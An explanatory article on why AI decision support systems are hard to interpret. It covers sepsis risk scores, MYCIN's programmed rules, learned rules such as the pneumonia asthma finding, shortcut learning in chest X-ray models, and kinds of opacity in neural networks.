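# Why AI-based decision support systems are hard to interpret: probabilistic outputs, self-generated rules and the black-box problem

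## What decision support systems do and what their users must interpret

A decision support system is software that gives a person information, a score or a recommendation for a decision the person then makes. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on military decision-making that Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives navigation apps that propose a route and travel sites that collect restaurant reviews as everyday examples. Hospitals, banks, courts and armies use the same general type of software for decisions with much more serious consequences. Some of this software now uses machine learning to extract its own rules from data, and its users often struggle to tell what its outputs mean or whether to believe them.

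A decision support system leaves the final decision to a person, unlike a system that decides alone, such as a fraud filter that blocks a card payment without involving a bank employee. The US Food and Drug Administration makes this distinction for medicine in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which programs it regulates. Under this guidance, software supports a clinician if it informs or influences the decision and its maker does not intend it to "replace or direct" the clinician's judgment.

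Supporting a decision is harder to distinguish from making one in practice than in theory. Holland Michel holds that a person who does exactly what the software proposes has still made a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in a December 2023 case on credit scoring, which *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024) describes. The German company SCHUFA sends banks a score that estimates a client's creditworthiness, and a bank employee formally grants or refuses the loan. Because the employees never contested the score, the Court treated it as a fully automated decision. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Holland Michel is concerned with who bears responsibility and the Court was concerned with whether anyone had really checked. Under both, the employee must be able to do something other than agree, and she can't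 do that sensibly unless she can interpret the score.

### From a patient's record to a decision

*Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026), an essay on mathematical methods in medicine, illustrates the difficulty with a hospital that uses software to predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software gives the patient in Bed 4 a 73 percent probability of sepsis within the next six hours. But when the clinician checks, the patient seems stable, with normal vital signs and no overt sign of infection. She must decide whether to escalate care anyway or trust her own judgment and wait.

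Either escalating or waiting can be the wrong choice. Researchers have linked each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4 percent increase in mortality (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Escalating for a patient who does not have sepsis leads to unnecessary tests and antibiotics, and takes staff time that another patient might need.

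The patient in Bed 4 is hypothetical, but real hospitals use similar software. The best-known example, and a convenient one for learning the vocabulary, is the Epic Sepsis Model from the US health records company Epic Systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, by the company's own count, 731 hospitals used the model's current version in August 2025.

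The software takes its input from the patient's record, and each item of input is called a **feature**. Epic's features include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medications and procedures. Records have gaps, and someone has to decide how the software handles them. The version that Dutta and colleagues tested treated a missing entry for oxygen delivery as a patient breathing room air, but left other missing entries blank. A clinician who sees only the final score would have no particular reason to suspect this.

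The features go into the **model**, the function that turns them into an output. Inside the model sit adjustable numbers called **weights**, which help determine how much each feature counts. Take an invented model with only three features: lactate (a substance that often builds up in the blood of very sick patients), heart rate and age. Suppose their weights are 6, 0.2 and 0.1. A 70-year-old with a lactate level of 4 and a heart rate of 110 then scores

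6 × 4 + 0.2 × 110 + 0.1 × 70 = 24 + 22 + 7 = 53.

The lactate weight of 6 comes from training rather than being set by a person. Training runs the model on past patients whose outcomes are known, compares each score with what happened, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If this patient later developed sepsis, the score of 53 was too low, and a lactate weight of 6.5 would have raised it to 55. After many thousands of such corrections the weights settle, and they stay fixed while the model processes new patients.

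The past cases are the **training data**. At the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues trained Epic's model on about 250,000 patient encounters from the first five months of 2023. Real models are much larger than the toy model. Mangalam and Kiyono consider one with hundreds of variables and millions of learned numbers. Epic's current model combines many small decision trees, so the numbers it learns in training are mostly cut-off points and the amounts that each branch adds to the score.

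The model produces a **risk score**, a number expressing the estimated likelihood of the outcome. Epic's model calculates a score between 0 and 100 for every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes. The hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it sets off an alert. The clinician then has to combine the score with whatever else she knows, including things that aren't in the record, such as how the patient looked an hour ago.

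### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of decision support uses **programmed rules**, which are written by a person rather than learned through training. For example, when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin, the software checks the patient's latest potassium result and displays a warning if it is low, because low potassium makes digoxin more dangerous. The FDA lists this among its examples of clinical decision support, along with warnings about drugs that interact badly. The approach goes back to research programs of the 1970s such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections. Systems built on expert opinion and guidelines still make up the majority in medicine, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*. Armies use programmed rules as well. For example, a tool that calculates how far an aircraft can fly from its fuel and speed applies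 the same formula every time.

The sepsis software belongs to the second kind, **models trained on data** that output a score. SCHUFA's credit score reaches its user in the same form. So does the output of COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system that takes answers about a defendant's criminal history, behavior and personal circumstances and turns them into scores for risks such as violent reoffending. Judges often consult these scores, Barot notes, when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. (Statistical scoring is older than the current wave of machine learning, and some of the models behind such scores are fairly simple.)

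Military planners want trained models for tasks that are hard to reduce to formulas. Such a model identifies a missile by comparing an object with the things people labeled as missiles in its training data, rather than by applying a written definition. The ICRC expects outputs to become more ambitious and to include, for example, an 85 percent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank, together with a recommendation to strike it with long-range artillery. Much of the appeal is speed. In a 2003 experiment that Holland Michel cites, a planning tool cut one planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes.

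**Language models** are the third and newest kind. They learn from large amounts of text and answer in text, so their output might be a list of possible diagnoses, a draft treatment plan or a page of advice. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses*, an early experiment, compared one with physicians on this kind of task. Barot argues that someone thinking of buying a property might reasonably ask ChatGPT for advice, but that it would be unreasonable to let it make the final decision.

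One product can combine these kinds. A sepsis alert, for example, is a trained model with a programmed rule on top that notifies the nurse if the model's score exceeds a threshold. The rule is easy to understand, but it doesn't help users interpret the score.

### Understanding an output and evaluating it

*Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024), written for the research unit of the French data protection authority, separates two tasks for the user of a decision support system, such as a clinician. The user first has to *understand* the output, which for a score means knowing the scale and which values count as critical. The user then has to *evaluate* the output by judging whether it is sound in this case, and accept it, correct it or set it aside.

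A score that looks like a percentage may not be one. In the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, an Epic score of 60 did not mean a 60 percent risk of sepsis. The same score can also mean different things in different health systems. Wong and colleagues calculated the threshold that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases in each of four US health systems, and got 14, 29, 35 and 37. If all four systems aimed to catch that share of cases, a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert in two of them but not in the other two.

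To interpret a sepsis score, a clinician also needs to know which definition of sepsis the model uses. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. They had trained their model on the broadest definition, so a clinician who had a narrower one in mind would misinterpret the score even if they read the number correctly.

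A good manual and some training can fix all of this, but evaluation is harder. Mangalam and Kiyono point out that the clinician's choice depends on why the model flagged this patient. A score of 73 percent may reflect a subtle pattern in the vital signs that tends to come before a collapse, in which case she should act even though the patient looks well. But the screen would show the same score if the patient's medication list merely resembled those of past patients who had sepsis, and then she would have much less reason to act.

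The clinician has little to check the score against. Barot observes that anyone who wants to propose a better score would usually have to reproduce the inference that led to the first one. The clinician can order more tests, which is often sensible, but that amounts to redoing the diagnosis, which is the work the software was meant to save. She may not have time for it either. The FDA regulates sepsis alarms as medical devices partly because a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently.

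Barot draws the distinction from a 1999 experiment in which Goodwin and Fildes gave people statistical forecasts for marketing decisions. Participants mostly ignored reliable forecasts and tended to make them worse when they adjusted them. Barot thinks they could not interpret the numbers and so had no good way to decide when to use them, though stubbornness is another possible explanation. The study long predates modern machine learning, which suggests that part of the problem is interpreting a bare number and would remain even if the model behind it were simple.

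How hard it is to understand and evaluate an output depends on the kind of system. The digoxin warning is easy to understand and evaluate because the clinician knows what low potassium means and can look up the result herself. A language model's answer is usually very easy to understand because it is written in ordinary prose, but that is part of why it is hard to evaluate. An invented name or fact can appear in an otherwise coherent passage and read just like the accurate text around it.

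### Three obstacles

Trained models are hard to evaluate for three reasons. The first is that no one wrote their rules. *Shaping Our Tools* (2020), a book chapter on algorithms in the professions, contrasts older expert systems, whose engineers programmed in the knowledge of skilled people, with predictive models that derive their rules from data. A doctor who doubts the digoxin warning can look up the guideline behind it. If some combination of age and medication raises the sepsis score, the model uses that combination because it reduced prediction errors on past patients, and perhaps no one has considered whether it makes medical sense.

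Often people can't read the learned rules and judge them afterwards, because no one can follow the computation. Every step of the arithmetic is exact and an engineer could trace it, but a trace through millions of weights would not give a clinician a reason to evaluate. Such a system is called a black box, and the problem is called opacity, which also has other sources, such as trade secrecy. Not all learned rules are opaque. *Shaping Our Tools* counts logistic regression, a close relative of the weighted sum above, and small decision trees among the models that people can understand fairly easily, and puts neural networks and large combinations of models among the difficult ones. Epic moved from the first group to the second when it replaced its original logistic regression with the current collection of trees. The newer version did better in all four health systems that Wong and colleagues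 studied, but each had also tuned it on its own patients, so the change in the type of model may not explain all of the improvement.

The last obstacle is that *the answers are probabilities*. If a sepsis model gives a patient a 73 percent risk and she never develops sepsis, the score may still have been right, since about 27 in every 100 patients with a true risk of 73 percent will not develop it. Checking a model's calibration, which is how closely its stated risks match what happens, requires a large group of patients. This uncertainty is different from randomness in the software. Holland Michel writes that systems based on machine learning may produce different outputs for the same input. That is true of language models, which usually choose their words partly by chance, but a sepsis model with fixed weights returns the same score every time for the same record.

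## How programmed rules and learned rules differ

MYCIN, the infection adviser that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, is still one of the best examples of programmed rules because its developers documented almost everything they did. A doctor typed in facts about a patient, and the program listed organisms that might be causing the infection and the drugs to use against them. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, which the programmers had worked out with infectious disease specialists. According to Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System*, MYCIN had 200 rules at first and almost 500 by 1978.

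### A rule that someone wrote

The main example in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) is Rule 543, which concerns patients who take steroids. The rule has four conditions: the patient has meningitis, the meningitis is bacterial, "only circumstantial evidence is available for this case" (roughly, no laboratory has identified the organism yet), and "the patient is receiving corticosteroids". If all four hold, the program concludes that there is evidence for "e.coli (.4), klebsiella-pneumoniae (.2), or pseudomonas-aeruginosa (.1)".

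The numbers in parentheses are **certainty factors**, which run from −1 to +1. At +1 the program treats a statement as established and at −1 as ruled out, while 0 means that there is no evidence or that the evidence on both sides balances. The specialist who writes a rule picks its certainty factor. To apply the rule, the program takes the certainty of the weakest condition and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. In an example of Shortliffe's, the stain of an organism is certain (1.0), its rod shape fairly certain (0.8) and its need for oxygen less so (0.6). A rule with a factor of 0.8 then supports the conclusion that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria with a certainty of

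0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

Suppose a second rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.4. The program combines two positive certainties x and y as x + y(1 − x), which gives

0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.688.

Each new piece of evidence raises the total by part of the remaining distance to 1. If the total stays at 0.2 or below, the program treats the conclusion as unknown.

Most of these certainty factors combine likelihood with the harm of being wrong, as MYCIN's developers explain in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, so the 0.4 for E. coli does not mean that 40 in 100 such patients have it. One rule for burn patients gives more weight to Pseudomonas than to other organisms that can also infect burns, partly because Pseudomonas is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A later analysis, *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that the original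 definition of the factors contradicts the formulas that combine them.

In practice this seems to have mattered less than one might expect. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding all the certainty factors to coarser scales. Even when the only values left were 0, 0.5 and 1, the recommended drugs changed in just three cases, although the list of suspected organisms changed in nine. The developers say this is because one drug usually works against many organisms.

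### What WHY and HOW displayed

Whenever MYCIN displayed a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. In a session that Clancey reproduces, the question is whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defenses against infection. The first WHY displays a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. The second displays the next step in the reasoning, that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received steroids. The third displays Rule 543, with the conditions already established listed separately from the one still open. The doctor can now see that the general question about the patient's defenses is there because steroids affect which organism to suspect.

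HOW works in the other direction, from a conclusion back to what produced it. In an example from *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, a doctor asks how the program determined the way an organism takes up oxygen, and the program cites Rule 027 and its certainty factors. When the doctor asks the same about the organism's stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

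The program took its explanations from a record it kept of every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried for each goal, and whether each rule had succeeded or which of its conditions had failed. The programmers had built all the rules from about 60 standard components, each with an English template. The program could therefore translate any rule into a readable sentence and show the doctor the rule that had actually produced the conclusion.

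### What the rules left out

Clancey found the limits of this when he worked on GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. He had expected to reuse the WHY and HOW displays and found it "completely surprising" how little they helped students. A student who wonders why steroids point to E. coli can display Rule 543, but the rule doesn't include the reason, which is that steroids weaken the body's control over organisms that normally live in it, including E. coli. The program didn't contain this explanation or even the statement that E. coli is a bacterium.

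The missing reasons matter most in unusual cases. Another of MYCIN's rules forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. A doctor who knows this can sensibly break the rule for, say, a child with a dangerous infection that no other available drug would treat. If she had only the rule, she could not tell whether her patient was an exception.

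Some of MYCIN's behavior had reasons that its rules didn't state. One rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17. This check only kept the program from raising the subject with children and wasn't medical evidence. Other behavior had no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, so it might ask about alcohol before steroids simply because rule 535 comes before rule 543.

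The experts did not always have a justification to record. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or were slow and tentative in offering a reason. Programmed rules can be traced, then, without being fully explained. But a person chose each rule for some reason, and a doctor who doubts it can look for that reason in a textbook or ask a specialist.

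### How training produces a rule

A learned rule has no author to ask. The easiest way to see where it comes from is to carry out a training step by hand, using logistic regression, one of the simplest models that learn from data. Its formula is

p = sigmoid(w·x + b).

Here x is the patient's features, w is their weights, and w·x is the same kind of weighted sum as in the toy sepsis model. The constant b sets the starting level. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. It maps 0 to 0.5 and large negative numbers to values near 0.

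Suppose the model is to predict whether a pneumonia patient will die, and its only feature is asthma, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both w and b start at zero. The first patient in the training data has asthma and survives, which the data record as y = 0 (a death would be y = 1). The calculation goes as follows:

1. The model's prediction is sigmoid(0 × 1 + 0) = 0.5.
2. The error is p − y = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the prediction was too high.
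3. The asthma weight changes by −0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.05. The 0.1 is the learning rate, a setting that keeps each step small, and the 1 is the patient's value for asthma.

The constant b also drops by 0.05. If the next patient is another survivor with asthma, the prediction is sigmoid(−0.1), or about 0.475, and the asthma weight falls by another 0.0475.

One survivor proves nothing about asthma, of course. Survivors without asthma also lower b, but they leave the asthma weight alone, because their value for the feature is 0. What decides the weight in the end is whether patients with asthma die more or less often than the model predicts. Say that the model has reached a prediction of 11 percent for everyone, and that 5 out of 100 patients with asthma die (an invented figure). Each of the 95 survivors lowers the weight by 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011, and each of the 5 deaths raises it by 0.1 × 0.89 =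 0.089. If the predictions stay fixed while we add these up, the total change is

−95 × 0.011 + 5 × 0.089 = −1.045 + 0.445 = −0.60.

If 11 of the 100 had died, the changes would have canceled out. Instead, further rounds of training lower the weight to about −0.85, where the model predicts a 5 percent risk of death for patients with asthma and its errors average zero. The model has now learned the rule "asthma lowers risk", and training did not require anyone to ask why these patients survived.

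### The asthma rule in real data

Researchers encountered this rule in the mid-1990s while trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues described the project and revisited its data in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

The project compared several kinds of model by their AUC, which is how often a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network reached 0.86, well above logistic regression at 0.77.

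The researchers were also testing a method that learns from data but produces readable if-then rules. One of its rules was that a patient with a history of asthma has a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But if a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that had lowered their risk.

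The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have fixed that, for example by removing the asthma feature or retraining the network without those patients. They decided against the network because they did not know what else it might have learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned to rate them as safe to send home. The researchers used logistic regression instead. Its asthma weight was also negative, but anyone could see that and change it to zero or a positive number.

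This caution had a price. A model with an AUC of 0.77 ranks patients less well than one with 0.86, and some of the patients it misjudges could also come to harm. By 2015 Caruana and colleagues thought they could avoid most of that trade-off with an **additive model**. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, so the contribution of age, for instance, has to rise or fall in a straight line. An additive model learns a separate curve f for each feature and adds up the results:

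score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

The same sigmoid function converts the score to a probability. A person can view each curve as a graph. The curve for age stays flat up to about 50, rises slowly until the mid-60s and then climbs quickly. The model also included ten terms that each combine two features, displayed as colored maps.

Researchers trained the additive model on pneumonia data from the 1990s project, with 14,199 patients, 46 features and a death rate of just under 11 percent. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the additive model roughly matched it.

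The graph for asthma showed the familiar pattern of lower risk for patients who have it. An expert can fix this by deleting the term or by redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the score. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, deleting one doesn't change the average prediction. In the other graphs, the researchers found two similar patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, possibly because these patients get care earlier or more aggressively. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 because the dataset had no values in that range. Someone had entered normal heart rates as 0.

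Seeing that a rule is bad does not show what should replace it. If nearly all patients with asthma received intensive treatment, the records can't show how they would do without it. Whoever redraws the graph therefore has to choose a number using medical judgment, and that part of the model becomes a programmed rule. Deleting the term is safer in one respect, but related features such as wheezing may still carry some of the pattern.

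The method also depends on a doctor noticing that something looks wrong. Everyone noticed the asthma rule because it contradicts what doctors know, whereas a false but plausible rule might well pass. And there may be too many graphs to check. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, for predicting which patients would soon return to hospital, from 3,956 features, and they concede that experts cannot examine every term of a model that size. They suggest sorting the terms by importance. (Some researchers go further than they do and argue that high-stakes decisions should rely only on models that people can read.)

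### Rules in an unfamiliar vocabulary

Asthma is a concept that doctors use, but many learned rules rest on features that no expert would have picked. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell illustrates this with a small spam filter. The filter treats an email as a list of the words in it, regardless of their order. Training gives each word a weight according to how well it helps separate spam from ordinary mail, and "our" and "click" are among the words with the largest weights.

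A person usually recognizes a scam email by other signs, such as a stranger with a fortune in a foreign bank who urgently needs help moving it. The filter has no feature for a suspicious story. It gives "our" a large weight because the word helped to sort the training emails, perhaps because businesses like to write about "our products" and "our prices". Someone could read every weight in this filter and understand the arithmetic without finding anything they would accept as a reason from a colleague. Learning that she writes "our" too often would not much help the owner of a small shop whose newsletter keeps landing in spam folders.

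### Shortcuts in medical images

A model trained on images can pick up on anything in them, including things unrelated to the disease. **Shortcut learning** occurs when a model relies on a convenient cue instead of the medical sign it should detect. The definition in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds that such a model fails when the cue is removed or reversed, or when the model is used somewhere the cue no longer goes with the disease.

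A well-documented example concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and saw that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed belonged to patients without a drain. He then labeled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

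The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected the easier cases. Those cases are also less important to detect, because doctors have already found and treated the collapsed lung, while an untreated one can be fatal. As with asthma, the model had learned from traces of earlier treatment in the data.

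A gap between the two groups does not prove that the network looks at the drain, because collapses that need a drain may also be larger and easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) has somewhat better evidence. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models perform differently for men and women, and drains were more common in one sex than in the other. After the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the performance difference was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the difference between the sexes.

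Newer models still have this problem. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that learn by matching X-rays with text such as radiology reports. On a measure suited to rare conditions, five of the six scored higher on images with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30. The sixth did not, but it had done no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax in another dataset.

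In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of one of those six models, using the same public X-ray collection as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in 2019. However, some of the drain labels were wrong. Software had generated the labels for patients without pneumothorax, and when the researchers looked at five of those images, three labeled as having no drain contained one. Errors like these put images in the wrong group, so the real gap could be larger.

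Researchers have also begun to automate the search for shortcuts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes AI agents that inspect visual patterns extracted from a pneumothorax classifier. For each pattern, an agent rates from 0 to 10 how likely it is to be a misleading cue, such as a drain, an electrode, the image border or printed text. This is much faster than having a radiologist go through the errors, but it relies on an observer being able to recognize the cue. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), networks have exploited cues that are not obvious to people, as well as visible ones such as the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin.

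Performance figures may not reveal a shortcut either. *Mask of Truth* covered up parts of medical images and tested whether neural networks could still classify them. For chest X-rays, it found strong evidence that the networks relied on irrelevant regions. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the performance figures showed no sign of a shortcut, although other analyses suggested that one could still be there. A network can rely on an irrelevant feature even when it uses the correct part of the eye.

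### Editing, testing and retraining

The table sets the two kinds of rule side by side.

| | Programmed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A person or group | None; a training procedure extracts it from past cases |
| Reason | Usually exists, though often outside the software | It reduced prediction errors on the training data |
| Vocabulary | Terms that the profession uses | Any feature that helps prediction, with or without a name |
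| Editing | Rewrite the rule, then check how it interacts with the others | Change a weight or graph if people can read it; otherwise change the data or training and retrain |
| Testing | Check individual rules, then the whole system on cases | Check performance on many cases, including subgroups and other sites |
| Change after retraining | None, unless a person edits it | Possible with every new round of training |

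In practice, programmed rules have less of an advantage over learned rules in editing than in other respects. MYCIN's designers wanted each rule to be independent, so that an expert could add one without worrying about the rest. In 1976 Victor Yu gave some of the meningitis rules he was writing certainty factors as low as 0.05 or 0.1. None of these would count alone, because the program disregarded anything up to 0.2, but ten rules with a factor of 0.1 combine to about 0.65. In emails that *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints, his colleague Clancey objected that nobody could judge such small pieces of evidence without considering which others would appear beside them. Another colleague, Jan Aikins, doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the program worse. She seems to have been right, since Clancey reported five years later that people who hadn't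 written the rules found them hard to modify.

The rules in a trained model depend on each other more than programmed rules do, because training sets all the weights together. If wheezing and asthma often occur in the same patients, the weight for each depends on the weight for the other, and someone who corrects only the asthma weight leaves the wheezing weight at a value that no longer fits. A neural network usually has no single asthma weight to correct, because the influence of each feature is spread across many weights.

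Testing a programmed rule can be direct. For the digoxin warning, a tester enters a low potassium value and sees whether the message appears. A tester can also change one feature in a trained model and watch the score move, but a changed score doesn't show whether the model is right to respond that way. Checking that takes many cases with known outcomes, and the choice of cases matters. If the test images come from the same hospital as the training images, a shortcut that worked in training will work in the test too, and the model will look better than it is.

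*Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* cites a 2025 review of 44 studies that applied deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to Alzheimer's disease. Only 15.9 percent of the studies reported a test on outside data, and 79.5 percent did not control for confounders, which are factors such as age or scanner type that can produce a misleading association. In one comparison, accuracy fell by 28 percentage points once the researchers validated the model properly. These were research models rather than products in clinical use, so the figures may be a poor guide to commercial software.

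Test results for a learned rule apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Mass General Brigham's version of Epic's sepsis model, for example, was trained on its own patients, so clinicians at another hospital can be using the same product with different rules. Manual corrections are also easy to lose. If an expert sets the asthma weight to zero and the hospital later retrains the model on the old records, the negative weight will return unless someone repeats the correction or removes the feature.

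New records can also change the rule. Suppose the hospital in the worked example stops sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and 15 out of 100 of them now die instead of 5, while other patients do as well as before. Retraining on the new cases changes the asthma weight from −0.85 to about +0.36. Asthma now raises the predicted risk instead of lowering it, but a clinician who sees only the final score cannot notice the reversal.

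## Why a trained model cannot be read from its contents

If the hospital's retrained model is a logistic regression, anyone allowed to open it can find the reversed asthma rule in seconds, because the weight for asthma is a single positive or negative number. Most newer models have no single number that shows the effect of asthma. Burrell separates three reasons why a person may be unable to tell how a system reached its output, each of which needs a different remedy: secrecy, a lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how these models compute and how people reason.

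### Secrecy, skill and mismatch

Companies keep models secret to protect their business, and sometimes to stop people from gaming them, as spammers would if they could read a filter's weights. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity and doesn't have to be public, since an auditor can inspect a model and keep the details confidential.

A published model is still opaque to someone who can't read it. Few doctors or judges read program code, and fewer still would know what to look for in a trained model. Burrell's proposed remedy is education. This kind of opacity depends on what the person looking at the model knows. Wood and Rebera (2026) apply this point to the military in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. A developer may understand a program that is a black box to the soldier who has to use it.

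The mismatch remains even for an expert with full access. Training adjusts many weights together to reduce errors, and nothing in the procedure favors intermediate steps that a person would recognize. Burrell offers no way to eliminate this problem. Developers can choose a simpler model, institutions can decide against machine learning for some critical decisions, and auditors can test a model's outputs without understanding how it produces them.

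The Epic Sepsis Model is hard for its users to interpret because it is proprietary, most clinicians aren't programmers, and the score adds up the results of many decision trees. Even if Epic published every tree and hospitals hired people to read them, those people would still struggle to say in general terms what the model responds to.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

An expert with full access to a program can also understand some aspects of it but not others. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. *Functional transparency* means knowing the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. *Structural transparency* means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

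A person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists had long used two software packages that calculate the same quantities by known methods. When scientists on the Dark Energy Survey compared the results, they found coding errors that the field had not noticed. Knowing the algorithm had not helped, because the errors were in its implementation.

Creel illustrates a lack of run transparency with a risk score for reoffending. Such scores often use a defendant's number of prior arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same conduct, the score will be biased against that group. Nobody can detect this bias from the algorithm or the code alone, without knowing how the arrest data came about. The oxygen entries in the sepsis software are a smaller example of the same problem. A programmer can see in the code that a blank entry counts as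 breathing room air, but has to check tonight's data to see whether the entry for Bed 4 was blank.

Neural networks are unusual because their detailed steps are available but their algorithm is not. With the weights and an input, a patient person could calculate the response of every part of a small network and predict its output. Creel argues that they still would not know why the network classifies correctly or how much each part contributed. They would also learn little about the next case from tracing this one. A popular definition calls a model transparent if a person can step through the calculation for a prediction in reasonable time. Creel objects that a program might have one very short path, such as one that stops immediately with an error message, and be impossibly complicated everywhere else.

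### A weight without a fixed effect

A neural network does not go straight from features to output. It first calculates intermediate numbers, called **hidden units**, which are arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum and puts it through a simple function. A common choice replaces negative results with zero, written max(0, …). Here is a network with two features, a and b, and two hidden units:

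h₁ = max(0, a + b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2 × h₂

In an invented example, a is 1 if a patient has an underactive thyroid, b is 1 if the patient takes thyroid hormone, and the output is a warning score.

| Underactive thyroid (a) | Takes hormone (b) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This makes medical sense because a warning appears when a disease is untreated or a hormone is taken without the disease, but not when the disease is being treated.

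Now suppose someone tries to read the rule off the input weights. Both features enter both units with a weight of +1, so taking the hormone appears to raise the score. It does for a patient without the disease, from 0 to 1. For a patient with the disease it lowers the score from 1 to 0. The unit h₂ causes the change, because it stays at zero until a + b exceeds 1. Below that point the output is a + b. Above it, the output is

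(a + b) − 2 × (a + b − 1) = 2 − (a + b),

so the effect of b switches from +1 to −1 although no weight has changed. This is an **interaction**: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

A plain weighted sum can't make one feature's effect depend on another. If the output is 0 with neither feature and 1 with either one alone, it must be 2 with both. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues built would need a special term for the pair, and it had ten such terms. But 46 features form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and a network can use any of them without anyone choosing which. Ten hidden units that can each be at zero or above it have up to 1,024 combinations, each with its own formula for the output.

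A person can work out the two-unit network by hand, because interactions make a model hard to read only when there are many of them.

### Units that match no concept

The hidden units in a neural network may not correspond to concepts a person would recognize. If they did, a doctor could follow a sepsis network's computation through units that stood for dehydration or failing kidneys, and ignore the weights. Burrell examined a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. A person explaining how to tell a 7 from an 8 would probably mention bars and loops, but the network's hidden units, displayed as images, showed blotchy patterns that matched no such part. The patterns also changed when training was repeated from different random starting weights, so a name that fits a unit in one version of a model may not apply in the next.

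A trained model lacks neat parts partly because a single unit often helps represent several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to **superposition**, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

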